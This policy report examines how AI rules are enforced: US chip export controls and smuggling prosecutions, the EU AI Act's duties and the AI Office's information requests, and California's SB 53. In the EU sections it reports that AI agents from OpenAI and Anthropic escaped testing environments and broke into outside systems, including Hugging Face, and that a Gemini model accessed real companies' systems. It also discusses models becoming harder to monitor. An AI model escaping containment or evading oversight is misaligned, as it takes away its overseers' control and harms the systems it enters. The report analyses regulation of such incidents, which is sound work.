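In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules on equipment for making advanced chips and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. The following month, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that chip factories must make on their customers.

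In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries, and controlled the export of unpublished weights for models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and allied governments protested, and that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

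The Trump administration then relaxed the controls on China itself. On 8 December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip with about the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law in January. Applications to export chips to China now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 threshold.

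To qualify, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States, and they may not delay any American order. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep out prohibited users, and the exporter must list anyone in China, Russia and a few other countries who will use the chips remotely. The relaxation does not cover Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese firm has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

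BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that advanced chips need a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in another country. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences for the previous eighteen months, and that Trump officials disagreed about whether the rules had already covered such subsidiaries.

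Chinese companies could also rent chips instead of buying them. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity is not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a rule of November 2026 largely abandons this position for AI chips. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that capacity to about 750 H100s.

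This is a low threshold. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the cluster size in Biden's order. Running continuously at that theoretical speed, the chips would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations. A Chinese customer that stays below the limit cannot train a frontier model in one data centre in any useful time, though it can do plenty of other AI work. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

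The November rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. Licences were already required for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule also repealed the diffusion rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that this removed the control on model weights. That had been the only export control on trained models rather than on the hardware used to train them.

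### Prosecutions

In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) says that seventeen defendants have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips.

The largest case concerns servers that the press widely believes came from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, one of its co-founders; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including obstruction of justice and conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty,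 and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

The scheme shows how an inspection can fail. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes how a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Before a Commerce Department officer came to check that the servers were still in the warehouse, Sun and another broker allegedly filled it with thousands of non-working dummies, using a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. In three weeks of spring 2025 alone, the group allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth of servers.

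An investigation called Operation Gatekeeper produced the first convictions. The Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster, quotes the US attorney calling Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets". More than $50 million in transfers linked to China funded the scheme.

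Hao Global is an extreme case of a judgment-proof firm. No fine could have deterred it, but prosecutors could threaten its owner with prison. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), they have also charged two other businessmen in the same operation: Benlin Yuan with conspiring to violate export controls, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods.

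Other cases follow a similar pattern of front companies, false papers and a stop in a third country:

- Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whom agents arrested in California in August 2025, face a charge of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested*.
- Mathew Ho, Brian Raymond, Tony Li and Harry Chen allegedly exported hundreds of Nvidia chips through a front company called Janford Realtor. Prosecutors charged them in November 2025 with smuggling, conspiracy and money laundering, as reported by Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*.
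- Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China by way of Malaysia and Singapore. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports his arrest in October 2026 on export, smuggling and money-laundering charges.

Violating the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to only a year and a day in June 2026. The case still counts as enforcement level 4.

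Large companies have mostly appeared in these cases as witnesses. BIS began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips, in 2024, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police. Nvidia's decision comes close to level 5, a documented change of conduct. Given the timing, Nvidia likely acted because of the request, but this is not stated in the official timeline.

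The Justice Department then took over the investigation and had not announced any charges against Megaspeed by early December 2026. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness, not a target. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.

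Companies have paid large penalties over other goods. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. The joint statement claims that penalties across all export-control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but it gives no amounts, and the claim is doubtful. In 2023, under Biden, BIS fined Seagate $300 million over disk drives for Huawei. Eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion, so unless BIS has collected more than that, the comparison must rest on something other than total fines.

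### How many chips got through

Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who were caught. In the best-known estimate of the total, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The range is wide because the think tank inferred it from scattered evidence, such as news reports, rather than from a count.

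If the charges are true, a rough calculation from the court cases suggests that the low end of the think tank's range is too low. Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100 chips. Such a server normally holds eight chips, so the price was about $35,000 per chip. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would correspond to some 70,000 chips, the $300 million in Lui's case to about 8,500 and Hsu's $160 million to about 4,500. The Super Micro estimate covers two years and is probably too high, because some of those servers contained newer and more expensive chips. But if only a fifth of those purchases took place in 2024 and reached China, that network alone would have passed the think tank's lower bound.

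That also means one group could move a substantial share of the total before anyone stopped it. BIS has few people to prevent this. According to the same think tank, a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia, the region through which most of these shipments passed. One officer can check only a few sites, and the hair dryer episode suggests that even a site visit may not be enough. An electronic serial number check, in which the chips respond to a signal, would be harder to fake than a sticker.

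The chance that a smuggler gets caught has probably risen since 2024, given the number of new cases, but nobody outside the government can calculate it because the number of successful shipments is unknown. Demand is still strong enough that people keep trying. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* mentions that Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than any in the American cases described here.

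### Safety or rivalry with China

Whether chip controls belong among rules on catastrophic risk is debatable. Critics object that they serve American rivalry with China, and officials often describe them in similar terms. The stated reason for the January 2026 rule is the need to maintain "technological superiority." John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, said of the Super Micro case that his division enforces the controls to protect an American advantage. Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the controls since 2022 as part of a geopolitical effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for frontier models.

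The conditions for selling H200s support the objection. An exporter must prove that American customers are not waiting for the same chips, but not that the Chinese buyer tests its models for dangerous capabilities or has a safety framework. The controls also do not address risks from models trained in the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

Several of the rules were about weapons from the start. When it announced the October 2022 controls, BIS cited China's use of advanced computing for military systems, including weapons of mass destruction. Kelley Drye's summary of the December 2024 rules also mentions advanced weapon systems. The diffusion rule came closest to a safety measure. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from "malicious actors" while giving access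 to buyers who accepted certain safety and security measures. The rule's control on model weights would also have addressed the danger that someone obtains a finished model and removes its safeguards.

But the administration abandoned that rule, and the remaining controls fit the critics' description better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to threats to national security but does not name a catastrophic one. The controls may still reduce catastrophic risk as a side effect, because fewer companies can train frontier models if fewer can get the chips. They may also increase it if Chinese developers cut corners to catch up or if the two governments become less willing to cooperate. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how China reacts, and the enforcement record is not enough to determine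 that.

### Why chips are easier to police than models

Whatever their purpose, the chip controls show that the federal government can enforce a rule about AI when it wants to. This is partly because the duty is simple. A court doesn't need to know anything about AI to decide whether someone had a licence to ship a server to China. It would be much harder for a court to judge whether a developer had adequately tested its models for biological risks.

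Physical goods also leave evidence with people who have no interest in hiding it. A server has a serial number, and its sale and shipment leave records with the manufacturer, the shipping company, customs and a bank. In the Megaspeed case, BIS could ask Nvidia for its records. A smuggler has to deceive all of these parties, and each false document can be a separate crime, which is why so many of the charges are for smuggling, fraud or money laundering. A developer that skips a safety test leaves no such records outside the company, and the evidence may consist of a conversation or the absence of a test.

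Criminal law also helps enforce the chip export controls. Investigators can search premises, seize phones and offer a lighter sentence to a defendant who testifies against others. The Defense Production Act also allowed for prison, but only for wilfully refusing to comply. A company that answered every question truthfully could have built something dangerous without facing that penalty.

The duty to report computing clusters was the part of Biden's order that most resembled export control, because it concerned physical hardware. A data centre is a large building that uses a lot of electricity, so a government could have checked those reports from outside. Chips are attractive for verifying a treaty on AI for the same reason.

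The November 2026 rule moves export controls from shipments to services. When a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, only data crosses a border. To apply the rule, BIS has to find out who a data centre's customers are, who owns them and how much capacity they use in total, including capacity spread across linked sites. A supplier breaks the rule only if it ships chips with "knowledge" of such use, and a data centre operator has a strong incentive not to question its customers closely. To counter this, the rule requires suppliers and operators to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

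There are also doubts about whether BIS has the power to do this. It earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its authority to remote access, which suggests that it thought existing law was insufficient. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", but they will already have the chips.

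## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns ordinary products, such as software that screens job applicants, but a few articles apply only to the most capable general-purpose models and require their developers to look for large-scale dangers in the models and reduce them. Developers that fail to do so face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. By early December 2026 its AI Office, which supervises these developers, had sent more than 30 requests for information but had not opened formal proceedings against anyone.

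### Which models the duties cover

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The duties fall on its provider, whoever develops the model and places it on the European market. They apply wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions.

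All providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. A systemic risk arises specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This covers more than catastrophic risk. California sets thresholds for deaths and financial damage, but the EU has set no minimum, so widespread discrimination could qualify too.

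A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of users.

The threshold is no longer very high. An H100 chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

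A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 expect developers to estimate the computation before a large training run, so the AI Office should often hear of a model months before its release. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computation used, but the Commission can reject the argument.

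### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act gives these providers four duties. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using a model. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

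A court would struggle to say whether a company had done enough testing, though it could easily tell if the company had done none. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the detail missing from the Act. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show it some other way.

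The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides risk into tiers, normally by what a model can do. The framework sets out the safeguards each tier requires and when the company expects to reach the next tier. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by the criteria in its own framework.

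The Code's commitment not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable resembles the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it still has that commitment to the EU, although it decides what risk is acceptable. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness, but a European authority can now read the company's criteria and ask it to justify them.

For each model, the signatory also writes a report on the model's capabilities, the risks it examined, the test results and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must give the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim report on time. In the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could argue that no deadline had passed, an argument a signatory could not make to the AI Office today.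 The public might still have to wait, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where needed to deal with the risks.

The Code also generally requires independent outside evaluators. It makes exceptions for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, and for a company that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that its own staff are enough.

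Signatories have a fixed number of days to send a first incident report, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights law

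They must send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A single death is enough to trigger the duty, so the AI Office should learn of accidents far smaller than the catastrophes the rules are meant to prevent.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the whole Code. The Commission's list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). When the list first appeared in August 2025, Amazon and IBM were also on it, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. No major Chinese developer had signed. Article 55 still applies to companies that do not sign, but the Code's deadlines do not.

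### From alert to fine

The Commission can act on its own initiative or on an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whose appointment it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Article 90 allows the panel to alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class but the Commission has not recognised this. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority and must include the facts and the reasons for concern. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to.

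Article 91 lets the AI Office demand documents from a provider and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. It can send these requests only to the provider, so it cannot use them to check the provider's answers against the records of the cloud company whose machines trained the model. In the Megaspeed case, by contrast, American export officials could compare a suspect's account with Nvidia's sales records.

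If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can demand access through the interface customers use or deeper technical access, including to source code, and it can appoint outside experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the detailed evaluation rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026. The rules also cover proceedings for imposing fines, including a company's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

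Until its powers under the Act began in August 2026, the Commission depended on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. At that point, only the British government's AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos directly. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would secure access if it needed to once its powers began.

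The new power may not be enough if the United States objects. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the American government had severely restricted the distribution of Mythos abroad, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test the model. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. A company given conflicting orders by the EU and the United States would have to disobey one of them, and it would probably fear the American government more.

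Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw or recall it. The Act's term for these is "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined, so they would count as orders at enforcement level 3. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern". The evaluation is the slowest and most technically demanding step towards an order. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Withdrawal works best on a model that runs on its developer's own servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and no one can recall the copies once they are on thousands of computers.

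Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is more, for a deliberate or negligent breach. The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 55 without first evaluating the model. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to the model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

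The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue, which is still far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, where a breach had a one-in-five chance of a sanction, a fine had to exceed $250 million to deter. The EU's maximum reaches that amount for any company with a turnover above about $8.3 billion. But it may be too small to deter if the safeguard delays a release. At the same one-in-five chance, a three-month delay would cost a company more than the expected fine if it lost more than 2.4% of its sales for those months. And because the fine depends on the previous year's turnover, a company whose revenue has tripled since then would pay at most about four days' current sales.

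The Commission's power to restrict a model is probably a stronger threat to a large developer than its power to fine. For a company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing those sales for eight weeks would cost about as much as the maximum fine. But the Commission might be reluctant to restrict a model, because European businesses that depend on it would also suffer.

### The requests of August 2026

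For the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office relied on talks with the companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as a "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office will continue them. Bertuzzi (2026) quotes an AI Office official saying in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information.

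The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose law firm represents providers of general-purpose models, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal briefings, gives 29 August, but that is too late for the first requests, because Borak (2026) reported on them on 26 August.

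One set of questions, for developers of the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and missing summaries of training data. A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training, and some reports therefore suggest that all of them had to explain their safety measures. Mondaq applies the figure only to the copyright set, which is more plausible because far fewer than 30 companies make frontier models. Mätzler's account fits this too, since he describes extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

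The documents count as compulsory demands, at the bottom of enforcement level 2, although they were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. But Article 91, as adopted in 2024, contains just one kind of request, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had also said that requests would become mandatory in August, as quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

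### Questions about the escaped agents

An official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The dates of these briefings are not public, so outsiders cannot check them against the Code's five-day limit.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests also covered whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The panel met that day to discuss loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves and the difficulty of monitoring models, according to the European Commission's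 *AI Scientific Panel*.

In November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen saying in Lisbon that they were sent the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who date such questions to October, but Virkkunen's account is first-hand and more precise, and it distinguishes the November questions from the earlier general ones.

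The AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission did not have complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

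That last remark shows a weakness in any rule that depends on incident reports. A company that reports no incidents may have had none, hidden one, or failed to notice one. Fines can discourage companies from hiding incidents, but they do little about unnoticed ones unless the law also requires monitoring good enough to catch the agent. The Commission's questions about monitoring are therefore at least as important as its count of incidents.

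The November questions seem not to have gone to Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Virkkunen said she knew of incidents at other companies, but she named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The AI Office may be handling Google through informal talks that are not public.

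KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November, though no other outlet has confirmed this date. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so the October headlines announcing an investigation were premature. By then the Commission had not followed up with a model evaluation, an order or a fine. The Commission says the rules have already made companies hand over information, but it has not given details. Nothing published so far shows that a request led a developer to change its practices, as level 5 would require.

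### Models that stay inside the company

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, and Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejects this argument in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying the law can be enforced "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Another Commission official made a narrower claim in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

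If the duties begin only when a model escapes, as the official says, then the developer has no duty under the Act to prevent the escape and can do little afterwards except report it.

Bloomberg's sources describe a better argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would have little purpose if the duty started at release. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise before a model is finished. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training.

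This argument works well for a model the company later releases. By then, the provider must have assessed the risks of the model's development, and an escape during testing is evidence of how well it did so. The argument is much weaker for a model the company never releases, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. The Act's preamble adds that the duties on models should not apply to a company's own model used only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

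A company could try to use that exception for a research model that helps its engineers design the next generation. The Commission could answer that the work is essential to the resulting products. It could also rely on the Code, because signatories promise to assess models they are developing or using, including those they do not sell. But the Code is voluntary, and a company can withdraw.

The gap matters more as companies keep more of their strongest models to themselves. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was sensible on safety grounds, but the Act applies fully only to released models, so the Commission has a weaker legal claim to supervise those that a company considers too dangerous to release.

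Another sentence in Article 2, which excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, might help the Commission. An agent that attacks real servers is operating in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data. A company whose agents escaped by accident can say that it intended no such trial. If the Commission imposes a fine on this basis, the courts will probably have to settle the question.

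### Models from before August 2025

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The cutoff is slightly arbitrary, since xAI released Grok 4 a few weeks before it and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after. The extra time does not cover the models involved in the 2026 incidents, which were all released after the cutoff.

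The grace period should matter less each month, because developers retire their old models and the most dangerous capabilities are in the new ones. Open-weight models are an exception, since people can keep using them for years after the developer has replaced them.

It can also be hard to decide when an old model becomes a new one. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as the same one if its original provider trains it further. A company could take a base model it released in July 2025, greatly improve it with reinforcement learning, and argue in early 2027 that the grace period still covered it. This loophole closes in August 2027. Until then, the AI Office can still question the company, which would need to explain why a much more capable model should count as an old one.

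### Whether the AI Office can check what it is told

The AI Office relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the means to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fining companies and removing models from the market.

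The Commission can partly address this. A false reply is itself punishable, and an evaluation under Article 92 would give the AI Office its own test results. The Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model have a separate channel for complaints about its provider. Either channel could reveal a breach that a company leaves out of its reports. But most of the people who know what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic work in the United States, where EU law does not protect them from dismissal.

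The AI Office's powers to verify are therefore adequate on paper, at least for released models, but it may not have enough staff to use them. It had 140 staff in June 2026, including 40 working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The New Indian Express gives a total of about 125 later in the year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain calls planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. For comparison, METR has six people working inside Anthropic, while the AI Office's 40 safety staff have to cover every developer.

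Benifei has asked the Commission to guarantee the AI Office political backing, operational independence, and the resources and technical staff to act quickly. Regnier says the rules are "fully fit for purpose", and the Commission says it has built the structures and skills it needs. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. He and the Scientific Panel, most of whose members work at universities and advise the Commission alongside their usual jobs, can help interpret the results of evaluations, but the AI Office still has to find people to run them.

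Victims' lawsuits could do some of officials' work, since plaintiffs have a reason to look for evidence that regulators lack the time to find. The EU has withdrawn a proposal that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable. The four members of parliament also criticise this withdrawal. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company would have to sue under national law if an AI agent broke into its servers.

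### The objection that the duties are too heavy

Many companies believe the EU asks for too much. When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act in its details, since Article 55 contains no risk tiers or five-day deadline. But the Act's general wording alone would leave developers even less certain about what to do, and a company that dislikes the Code's approach can propose another way to comply.

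Earlier that month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act. The Commission refused at first but later proposed an "omnibus" law, which is now in force. It postpones the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and in some cases August 2028. These are the rules that affect the most businesses. Lawfare notes that the law does not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93 over general-purpose models, which include the most advanced ones.

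The claim that the duties are a burden is most plausible for small developers. A safety team costing $3 million a year is a serious expense for a company that has spent $14 million on computing to reach 10^25 operations, but trivial for one that spends a hundred times as much on training. This is a reason to raise the threshold, which the Commission can do without a new law, rather than to weaken the duties for developers above it. In the meantime, a small developer can argue that its model no longer counts among the most advanced.

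The largest developers have a harder case to make against the Act. Many had promised in Seoul to test for severe risks and set limits on them before the Act required it, but their frameworks scored no more than 35% when measured against the practices of other dangerous industries. For these developers, the Act mostly adds the chance that someone will check what they do. The US government may resist such checks more effectively than the companies can. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, and both companies that the Commission is reportedly planning to investigate formally are American.

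## California's frontier AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety. Large developers must write and publish their own safety frameworks, and they face civil penalties for violating them.

Two disputes arose over the law in its first year. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. In August, a state official told legislators that the Hugging Face incident had not met the law's threshold for a report.

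### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in late September 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, hire outsiders for a yearly audit, and keep a "kill switch". OpenAI's leadership opposed the bill. Before the veto, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical".

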